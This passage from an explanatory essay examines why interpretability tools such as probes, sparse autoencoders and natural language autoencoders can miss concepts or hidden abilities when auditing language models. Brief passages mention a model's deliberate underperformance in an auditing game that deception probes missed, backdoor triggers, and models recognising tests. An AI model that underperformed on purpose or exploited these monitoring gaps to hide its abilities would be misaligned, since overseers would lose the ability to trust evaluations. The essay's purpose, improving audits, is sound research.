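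*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes how to interpret the control score. Its prompt-based probe scored 74 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe tested, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone, since the activations also contribute if they make each word easy to identify.

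Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, takes low selectivity to mean that a researcher can't tell whether the probe relied on irrelevant features. A control can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states, copied from a model's written reasoning, would help it recover the right answer. States from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the position. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

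These checks can't correct a probe that misses information, because they guard only against finding too much. They may even make that mistake more likely. Someone who chose probes by selectivity would often choose a linear one, and in Othello-GPT a linear probe with black and white labels misses nearly all the colour information.

### Editing the board

Even a selective probe may find information that the network never uses. To test whether Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues edited the activations partway through the calculation until the nonlinear probe's reading for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then let the network finish its prediction.

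If the network uses the board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the edited board. Li and colleagues counted the illegal moves that the network favoured and the legal moves that it missed. Over 1,000 edited positions, the network averaged 0.12 such errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. The results were similar for another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59. The network could not have seen those boards in training, so it must have worked out the legal moves from the edited representation.

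Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a much simpler edit. Their linear probe gives a direction in the activations for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on each square, and they added the direction they wanted. This left 0.10 errors per position after changing a disc's owner and 0.02 after removing a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. The simpler edit is more convincing because the method is less able to push the network towards the right answer.

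Other researchers have found similar representations. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a linear representation of the board. Editing it at certain layers changed the predicted moves, with the effect appearing about halfway through the network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and report up to 99 percent accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision.

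An edit that doesn't change the network's predictions is harder to interpret. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, the predictions changed only when enough layers were edited, perhaps because later layers could still use information from earlier, unedited ones, or because the network compensated for the edit. Someone who edited a single layer and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the board state to make its predictions.

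The network also doesn't always need the complete board. From about the middle of the game, it often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read every square correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler rules when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it probably uses more than one method. An evaluator who found no complete board at an early layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the network couldn't yet choose a legal move, even if the probe was accurate.

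### Language models

Large language models have no game rules to check a probe against, and we can't easily predict which combinations of features a linear probe can read. In an informal experiment with Llama-2-13B, a researcher put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities, half of which contained the word "not". A linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. This is an XOR, so the model must have represented the combination separately, although it had no obvious reason to. The same probe failed on a copy of the model with shuffled weights.

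Probes sometimes succeed where the model's own answers are poor. In *Structured but Silent*, linear probes on four language models predicted three properties of a user's request: whether it needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change anything in the world. The probes got all three right for 92.5 to 94.8 percent of requests. The models themselves, given the definitions and four examples, classified only 54 to 69 percent of the same requests correctly. An evaluator relying on those answers would have concluded that the models were not very good at recognising what a request involves.

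The gap between the probes and the models' stated answers probably overstates how much the models failed to express. The probes were trained on 1,600 labelled examples, while the prompts contained only four. Classifiers that saw only the text of the requests scored 83 to 86 percent after the same training, which also beat the models' stated answers. At least part of the probes' advantage could therefore have come from learning how the researchers labelled the requests. But misleading wording lowered the text classifiers' accuracy to below 40 percent, well under that of the probes, which suggests that the activations contained information the text classifiers did not capture. The paper acknowledges that a different prompt might have produced better answers.

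In a second informal experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, read about 4,000 invented records of website activity. Three failed logins locked the account, and logging out reset the count. The records never stated whether the account was locked. A linear probe identified the current state, out of six possibilities, 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for a classifier that used only the text. But when the model had to keep count to distinguish two failures from a locked account, the probe was right only 50.8 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. No layer did meaningfully better, and stating the rules in the prompt raised the figure only to 56 percent.

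The experimenters concluded that the model did not store the count. To check, they trained two more probes on separate halves of the data and looked at the cases the original probe got wrong. If the model had stored a wrong count, both new probes should have read the same wrong state. They agreed only 34 percent of the time, so they were probably guessing.

But a linear probe also does no better than chance when the information is present in a form it can't decode. Othello-GPT did represent the colours, yet two linear probes trained to classify pieces as black or white on separate halves of the Othello data might well have disagreed too. The agreement test is useful for ruling out a consistent mistake in the model, but it can't distinguish a missing count from one that needs a nonlinear probe or different labels. The experimenters tried other layers and another prompt, but reported results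 only for linear probes.

The probes also read the activations only at the current point in each record. A transformer can look back at earlier positions, so the model could have stored each failed login at the position where it occurred and counted them only when it needed the total. Trying more probes strengthens a negative result but doesn't prove that the information is missing. In the auditing game, several deception probes missed Oak's underperformance. The experimenters had also planned a behavioural test, in which the model would get a tempting task that a locked account would not allow, but they never ran it. If the model had reliably held back after three failures and gone ahead after two, that would have shown it could count them, whatever the probes had found.

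## Sparse autoencoders and the concepts they leave out

A researcher who trains a probe has to guess which labels the network uses, and in Othello-GPT the first guess was wrong. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels because it learns directions from the activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) mentions Othello-GPT as a case where a sparse autoencoder would have avoided the mistake.

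The lists of concepts that sparse autoencoders find in a network are still far from complete. If a list were complete, an auditor could conclude that any concept missing from it was also missing from the network. Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, calls plans that depend on such exhaustive interpretation "enumerative safety", and thinks many people were excited about sparse autoencoders because they seemed to be a step towards it.

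### More concepts than dimensions

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions by giving the concepts overlapping directions. For example, a toy network with only two activations could represent three concepts by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, with cats at (1, 0), bridges at (−0.5, 0.87) and poetry at (−0.5, −0.87). The network adds up the directions of the concepts a text mentions. To score a concept, we multiply each number in its direction by the matching activation and add the results.

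| The text mentions | Activations | Cats score | Bridges score | Poetry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cats and bridges | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None of them | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we treat negative scores as zero, the scores in the first two rows show the right concepts, although in a text about cats and bridges each concept scores only half what it should. When all three concepts are present, they cancel out and leave the same activations as a text that mentions none of them. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. It works much better in more dimensions, because random directions overlap less. Two random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016, compared with 0.5 here, so a network can fit in far more than 4,000 concepts with little interference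 between any two.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping concepts. It takes a list of activations x and computes a strength for each of the N entries in its dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N.

The coefficients wᵢ and bᵢ determine when a dictionary entry is active, and dᵢ is the direction it contributes. People or language models name each entry later by reading the texts on which it is most active.

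Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_N‖d_N‖).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalises the total strength of the active entries, which pushes most strengths to zero. This term includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

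This objective can suppress weak concepts entirely. Suppose a concept is present with strength a, and the dictionary has an entry of length 1 pointing in the concept's direction. If the autoencoder gives that entry strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. The best f is therefore always less than a, and if a is less than λ/2, the best f is zero and the entry stays off. Templeton and colleagues call this underestimation "shrinkage" and believe it significantly harms performance.

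The objective also favors common concepts over rare ones because it is an average over tokens. An entry that removes some error on one token in a thousand lowers the average a thousand times as much as an entry that removes the same error on one token in a million. If the dictionary has too few entries to represent every concept, its entries tend to represent the common ones.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the London boroughs

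In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported three dictionaries of different sizes, trained on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic had released that March. Earlier work had mostly used much smaller models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a commercial one. Many dictionary entries were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

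| Dictionary entries | Dead | Live, approximately | One divided by live entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained.

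Many of the entries were convincing. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Another responded to many kinds of programming error. When the researchers set it to a high value on correct code, Sonnet produced a made-up error message, so the direction affected the model's output.

The larger dictionaries made finer distinctions. An entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two entries in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Some concepts appeared only in the larger dictionaries. For example, a group of earthquake entries had no apparent counterpart in the smallest.

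Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60 percent of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. An auditor who relied on that dictionary would have wrongly concluded that Sonnet had no concept of the rest.

The search may have missed entries that did exist. The researchers gave Sonnet a phrase naming the concept, took the five most active entries on the phrase's last token, and had Sonnet describe what each entry responded to. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. An entry that ranked sixth or lower, or was poorly described, would have counted as missing.

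### A concept that appears once in a billion tokens

Templeton and colleagues then tested whether rare concepts were more likely to be missing. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and estimated how often each name appeared in the training data. Common elements almost always had an entry, while rare ones usually did not.

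For each dictionary, they found that a concept had a 50 percent chance of having an entry when its frequency was a little below one divided by the number of live entries. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live entries, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided.

If f is a concept's frequency and N the number of live entries, an even chance of finding the concept therefore requires roughly

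N ≈ 1/f.

For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, N is about one billion live entries, which matches Templeton and colleagues' estimate. This is more than 80 times the number in their largest dictionary. If 65 percent of entries were still dead, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion entries in total.

The computing power needed for training would grow even faster. It is proportional to the number of entries times the number of training steps. If a dictionary needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the amount of training data must also grow in proportion to the number of entries. The computing power then grows with the square of that number, so 80 times as many live entries would take about 6,400 times as much. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They expected that finding them all,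 in every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model had.

The billion-entry estimate has several limitations:

- It gives only an even chance of finding each concept. Near-certainty would take a larger dictionary.
- It extends a pattern from three dictionaries, all for one layer of one model, far beyond the largest of them.
- The concepts were single words with few other meanings. A skill such as finding a flaw in a network protocol may have no obvious name to count, and may not correspond to a single entry.
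- The frequencies came from a text search, which also counts other uses of a word such as "lead".
- Sonnet and the dictionaries learned from similar data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a concept being rare in the model's training from that of its being rare in the dictionary's.

The reconstruction can also contain information about a concept that has no entry of its own. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, an entry for large cities that are not capitals and an entry for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

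The same rule suggests that smaller dictionaries cover little. After the auditing game, researchers applied a dictionary with 65,536 entries to Cedar and Oak. If the rule held there too, and every entry was live, a concept would need to appear about once in 65,000 tokens to have an even chance of being included.

A backdoor trigger may not appear in the dictionary's training data, but it might still activate an entry for something related. Templeton and colleagues found that their entry for security vulnerabilities responded both to general discussion of vulnerabilities and to vulnerable code. This suggests that a dictionary trained on discussion of a danger might detect a real instance, though they call the evidence very preliminary. Such generalisation would help less with a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters.

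Even when a dictionary has the right entry, that entry's detection rate is uncertain. Templeton and colleagues could measure how often an active entry matched its description, but found it harder to measure how often text that matched the description activated the entry.

A dictionary entry doesn't show that the model has a dangerous ability either. The largest dictionary had an entry related to making biological weapons, but a model can represent that subject without being able to give useful help with it. Templeton and colleagues likewise distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying.

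### What is in the reconstruction error

A better reconstruction would not necessarily solve the problem, because explained variance is an average over tokens and rare concepts hardly affect it. Suppose a concept appears on one token in a billion and accounts for half the variance there. Leaving it out reduces the average explained variance by about 0.00000005 percentage points, so a dictionary that explained 99.99 percent of the variance could still miss it.

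Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the dictionaries leave out. They used existing dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, computed the error x − x̂ for about 247,000 tokens, and tried to predict the error from the original activations with a linear map.

If the dictionary has no entry for some direction, whatever the activations contain along that direction ends up in the error, where a linear map can predict it. A linear map could not predict the error if it were random noise. The map predicted about half of the error overall, and between 15 and 72 percent for individual dictionaries. A linear probe predicted the size of the error better, explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variance.

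Larger dictionaries had less of the predictable error, as one would expect if they were learning concepts that smaller ones had missed. But in the middle layers, the unpredictable error stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, as long as the average number of active entries was the same. Engels and colleagues suggest that this error mostly doesn't come from directions the dictionary hasn't learned yet. If so, adding entries may never remove it.

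They trained a new sparse autoencoder on each part to check whether the two really differed. The autoencoder trained on the unpredictable part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the predictable part, and its entries were slightly harder to interpret. Both differences are in the expected direction but small.

The model uses both parts of the reconstruction error. When Engels and colleagues replaced the activations with the reconstruction, the model became worse at predicting the next token. Restoring either part improved its predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. An auditor who looks only at the active entries therefore misses information that the model uses. The experiment measured average prediction quality, so it doesn't identify which abilities depend on that information.

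Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from a list they had made. The list consisted of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each sample. Some directions were active in about 6 percent of samples and others in only a few per million. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 entries and the correct average number of active ones.

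All four types of autoencoder in the test explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Most of the directions they recovered were the common ones.

Even when every direction was equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about two-thirds of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using mostly the wrong directions. Another type, which keeps a fixed number of active entries for every input, recovered 99.9 percent. Random directions in so few dimensions may be harder to separate than the concepts in a language model, so these percentages don't carry over directly to real dictionaries.

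Korznikov and colleagues also tested dictionaries for real language models, with some parts of each dictionary fixed at random values or kept close to them. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. In one version, training could still turn each direction up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even so, high scores on these tests are poor evidence that a dictionary contains the concepts the model uses.

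### Dictionaries compared with plain probes

When a researcher knows which concept to look for, a plain probe often works better than a dictionary. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with new jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's refusals). They also included requests that looked harmful but weren't, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous question.

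A linear probe on the full activations was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe on a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples, and a probe on about 20 entries did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the full-activation probe.

Marks objects that this did not test whether the dictionary was complete, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce better classifiers when researchers restrict them to a few entries. That seems right, and Smith and colleagues themselves say the model may not represent harmful intent as a single basic concept.

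But another of their experiments avoids this objection. They trained an ordinary linear probe on the reconstructed activations, with no limit on the number of entries it could use, and it also did significantly worse on the new prompts than a probe on the original activations. A perfect reconstruction would have given both probes the same numbers, so the dictionary had evidently lost information that helps to detect harmful intent, or at least made it harder for a linear probe to use. An auditor working from the dictionary's output could therefore miss harmful intent that a simple probe on the original activations would have found.

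*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 paper by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, reports a similar result for a wider range of classification tasks. Probes built on dictionaries sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods did not consistently improve performance. The paper does not rule out that dictionaries are useful for other tasks.

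A dictionary may have the advantage of suggesting what to look for. Smith and colleagues used theirs to notice that harmful and harmless prompts in their training data were formatted differently, so a probe could have learned the formatting instead of intent. They corrected this before comparing the methods, so the plain probe benefited too. Their team still decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

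Dictionaries may also do better than probes when examples are scarce. Templeton and colleagues built probes from the same few examples they had used to find dictionary entries, and couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions. This advantage doesn't help with a concept that has no entry in the dictionary.

### Descriptions in words

In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which describes a method that replaces the fixed dictionary with ordinary language. The method uses two language models, both derived from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives the activations at one position and generates a short description of them. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activations from that description alone.

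The researchers first trained both models on summaries of text, after which the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activations more accurately, while training the reconstructor on those descriptions. This raised the explained variance to between 60 and 80 percent.

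In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, converted both descriptions back to activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model changed its rhyme to match only about half the time, but this still shows that the description had picked up something the model used.

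The method also helped with auditing. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In a separate test, auditing agents that had the descriptions were better at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did.

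In all these successes, the method found something that was present. Because it isn't limited to a fixed list of entries, it might describe concepts that a dictionary would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list unpredictable gaps in coverage as a weakness of sparse autoencoders, but their method still leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained, and it is also trained to minimise average squared error. If a detail barely changes the activations, mentioning it does little to reduce that error, even if the detail matters to an auditor.

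The descriptions can also include false claims. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring positions are more likely to be true. An auditor can use these patterns to judge the claims in a description, but they don't help the auditor find anything the description omits.

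The researchers faced this problem when they used the descriptions to look for cases where the model internally represented a conversation as a test but its output didn't mention one. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluation transcripts than for real conversations, and less often when the evaluations were made more realistic. This suggests that the method detects some real cases. But there is no direct way to check whether the model represents a conversation as a test, so the researchers couldn't measure how many cases the descriptions missed.

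### Predicting behaviour from a transcript

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) compares three activation-reading tools with simply reading the transcript. The paper introduces CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour in a model's answers and investigates its causes. CHIVE samples 30 answers to each prompt and has another model pick out anything odd. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to see which edits change how often the behaviour occurs.

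The results provide questions with known answers. For example, one model made a coding error when a function's parameters had misleading names, and the question was whether renaming them would prevent the error. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also make five requests to one of the tools:

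- a sparse autoencoder
- a natural language autoencoder
- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations

None of the tools improved on the predictions Opus 4.8 made from the transcript alone. This held across two target models, three families of predictor, and several attempts to get the predictor to use the tools better.

The tools sometimes helped. In the coding example, the natural language autoencoder's description correctly suggested that the parameter names had misled the model. But in other cases the tools' output was misleading or left out the relevant information, which cancelled out the gains. The output usually described both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that might have caused it, but both were normally already visible in the transcript. It almost never indicated whether the feature had actually caused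 the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, and that all three tools had helped in earlier audits of models that researchers had modified. More sophisticated behaviour might be represented more clearly in the activations. They still find the result discouraging for cases where nobody can check the answer.

CHIVE measures whether the tools help explain behaviour that has already occurred, so it doesn't directly test whether they can rule out a hidden ability. Password-locked models and honest controls would allow a direct test. In CHIVE, the tools left out relevant information even when the behaviour was visible in the transcript, which suggests that they would also miss some hidden abilities.

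## Modular addition: an ability that forms before test scores show it

A researcher has to know how a network does a task to say exactly what a test score missed. Nobody knows this for a large language model, but researchers have worked it out for some very small networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied one that adds numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They identified the algorithm in the finished network, then examined earlier stages of training to see when it had appeared.

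### Grokking

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions and tested it on the rest. Each training step used every training example. The network soon answered all the training questions correctly, but its accuracy on the others stayed low for thousands of steps before rising to nearly 100 percent after around 10,000 steps. Researchers call this delayed success on new examples grokking.

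Even if an evaluator had tested the network at step 5,000 on every question it hadn't trained on, and graded every answer without error, the network would have scored low. The score would not have shown that the network was partway to learning a general method of addition.

### Addition by rotation

The network treats numbers as positions on a circle. For a frequency k, it represents the number a by the cosine and sine of the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. It does the same for b, combines the two to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b), and gives each possible answer c a score based on

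cos(w(a + b − c)).

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is 0 or another multiple of 113, which is when c is the right answer.

The method is easier to follow with addition modulo 5 and k = 1, where each number is a turn of 72 degrees from the one before. To add 3 and 4, we start with angles of 216 and 288 degrees. The network has only their cosines and sines, so it uses the standard identities:

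cos(216° + 288°) = cos 216° cos 288° − sin 216° sin 288° = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) ≈ −0.81

sin(216° + 288°) = sin 216° cos 288° + cos 216° sin 288° = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) ≈ 0.59

These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, which is the position of 2. To score an answer c, the network multiplies them by the cosine and sine of c's angle, respectively, and adds the two products.

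| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score goes to 2, the remainder of 7 divided by 5.

With 113 possible answers, a single frequency gives some wrong answers nearly the same score as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore adds up the scores for five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, that wrong answer would score about 1.4, and the right one would score 5.

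Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output and measuring the loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent, so the rest of the output was making the predictions slightly worse. When they instead removed the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) from the activations just before the output, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability. Few circuits in larger models have passed checks this thorough.

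### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the algorithm, the researchers could measure how much of it was present at any stage of training. They used two measures.

Restricted loss is the loss the network would have if only the circuit's part of the output counted. The researchers wrote the output as a sum of waves in a and b, kept only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five frequencies, and computed the loss from those. If restricted loss falls, the circuit is improving, even if the rest of the network's output outweighs the circuit's part.

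Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after only the five frequencies are deleted. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting five should do little harm to a network that relies on memory. If excluded loss rises during training, the network has come to depend on the circuit for answers it had memorised.

| Phase | Training steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
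|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The two ordinary measures barely changed for 8,000 steps while the network switched methods. The test score rose sharply only in the cleanup phase, when training removed the memorised answers. Until then, the memorising parts presumably added enough noise on new questions to hide the circuit's contribution.

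The cleanup results from weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The circuit needs smaller weights than a memorised list of answers, so the shrinking favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks did not grok, and with enough training examples there was no delay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that an explanation based on this difference in efficiency correctly predicted other effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising.

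Late in the circuit-formation phase, the network had a hidden capability in a fairly strict sense. The network needed only a few thousand more training steps on the same examples to show it. Someone who knew the five frequencies could also have brought out at least part of the ability immediately by filtering the network's output.

But these measures were not available during training. Nanda and colleagues read the frequencies off the finished network and then applied the measures to earlier stages, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as the usual procedure. An evaluator at step 5,000 would have needed to suspect this algorithm already to know to look at frequencies, and could then have searched the 3.8 million ways of choosing five out of 56. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the jump will come, and that the analysis took a lot of manual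 work for one small network and one task.

### When all ten tokens have to be right

In grokking, the test score stays low because of what happens inside the network. A score can also stay low while the answers improve, if the evaluator gives no credit for partly correct answers.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and is marked correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

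| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

A steady improvement in the first column appears in the last column as a long period of failure followed by rapid success. The size of the test also matters. At 50 percent per token, a model would score exactly zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

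*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) used this argument against a popular claim about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had described abilities that small models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 percent of the abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One required the answer to match a given text exactly, and the other gave a point only if the model ranked the correct option first.

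They then tested four models from the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict rule but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also created apparent jumps where nobody had reported any, for example by counting an image network as correct only if it got several images right in a row. They claim that some of the reported cases of sudden emergence are products of the analysis, but not that abilities never emerge suddenly.

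Several replies argue that scoring rules can create some jumps but do not explain all of them. The 2022 paper had already reported three tasks on which the jump remained under rules that gave partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions throughout training. Performance began to improve only when the models' general prediction loss fell below a certain level, even when the score was the probability of the correct option, which is a continuous measure. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scored models trained on addition by their worst token, a smooth counterpart of exact matching, and the models still fell into two separate groups. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) used continuous internal measures, as had been advised, and still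 reported discontinuities.

There is also an objection to counting wrong tokens. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the count did not separate hard questions from easy ones very well and was only weakly related to how often models got the whole word right. However, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, describes an analysis of thousands of public models in which none of twelve benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition.

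Some abilities probably improve smoothly, while others appear in a real jump. A score of zero understates what the model can already do if progress is smooth. If the jump is real, the score may be accurate for this model but a poor guide to the next one.

The test loss of Nanda and colleagues' network stayed high and flat while the circuit formed, even though test loss is a continuous measure of the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend. Changing the scoring rule to give partial credit for answers would not have revealed the circuit at that stage unless the evaluator also separated the circuit's contribution from the rest of the output.

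### Sampling until an answer passes

Evaluators can also make a test finer by keeping the strict rule and asking each question many more times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, prefer this because evaluators usually want to know how often the whole answer is right, which a smoother score doesn't measure. Their method samples answers to a question until a fixed number r, usually one or two, have passed. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. For example, if a model gives its second correct answer on attempt 40,000, its estimated success rate is one in 20,000.

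They trained models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters and allowed up to 100,000 attempts per question. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rose steadily with size. On three tasks (writing code, answering questions about dates and naming films from emoji), the success rate P roughly followed

P = exp(−cN^(−α)),

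where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants for the task. Hu and colleagues fitted this curve to the smaller models and used it to predict the largest.

| Task | Predicted success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, first series of models | 5.987% | 5.990% |
| Writing code, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Questions about dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming a film from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% |

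The first prediction is very close, but the last is off by about a fifth. All of them extrapolate only from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters.

Some abilities grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tested models on eight tasks that require picking up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, growth sped up as the models got larger, which they call accelerated emergence. They prove that growth would slow down on a task made of several steps that each improve according to the formula, so multi-step reasoning can't explain the result. They suggest that a model may contain more than one circuit for the same task, and that a faster-improving circuit takes over as models grow. They took this idea from the explanation of grokking as a competition between circuits, but they tested it only by showing that a curve with two circuits fits the data well. If they are right, a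 trend measured in small models could badly underestimate a large model's ability, because the circuit that later takes over contributes almost nothing at first.

On the other three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts per question. By the reasoning used earlier for triggers, 100,000 failures on one question give 95 percent confidence that the success rate on it is below about 3 in 100,000. This bound is far tighter than one from an ordinary test, but it applies only to that prompt and sampling method.

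Such rare successes matter more when they are easy to recognise. An attacker who can automatically check whether an exploit works can generate 100,000 attempts and keep the one that does. One correct set of instructions among 100,000 is close to useless if nobody can check them without a laboratory. The method also needs an automatic check, and it doesn't work for multiple-choice questions because guessing succeeds too often.

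### Steering before prompting

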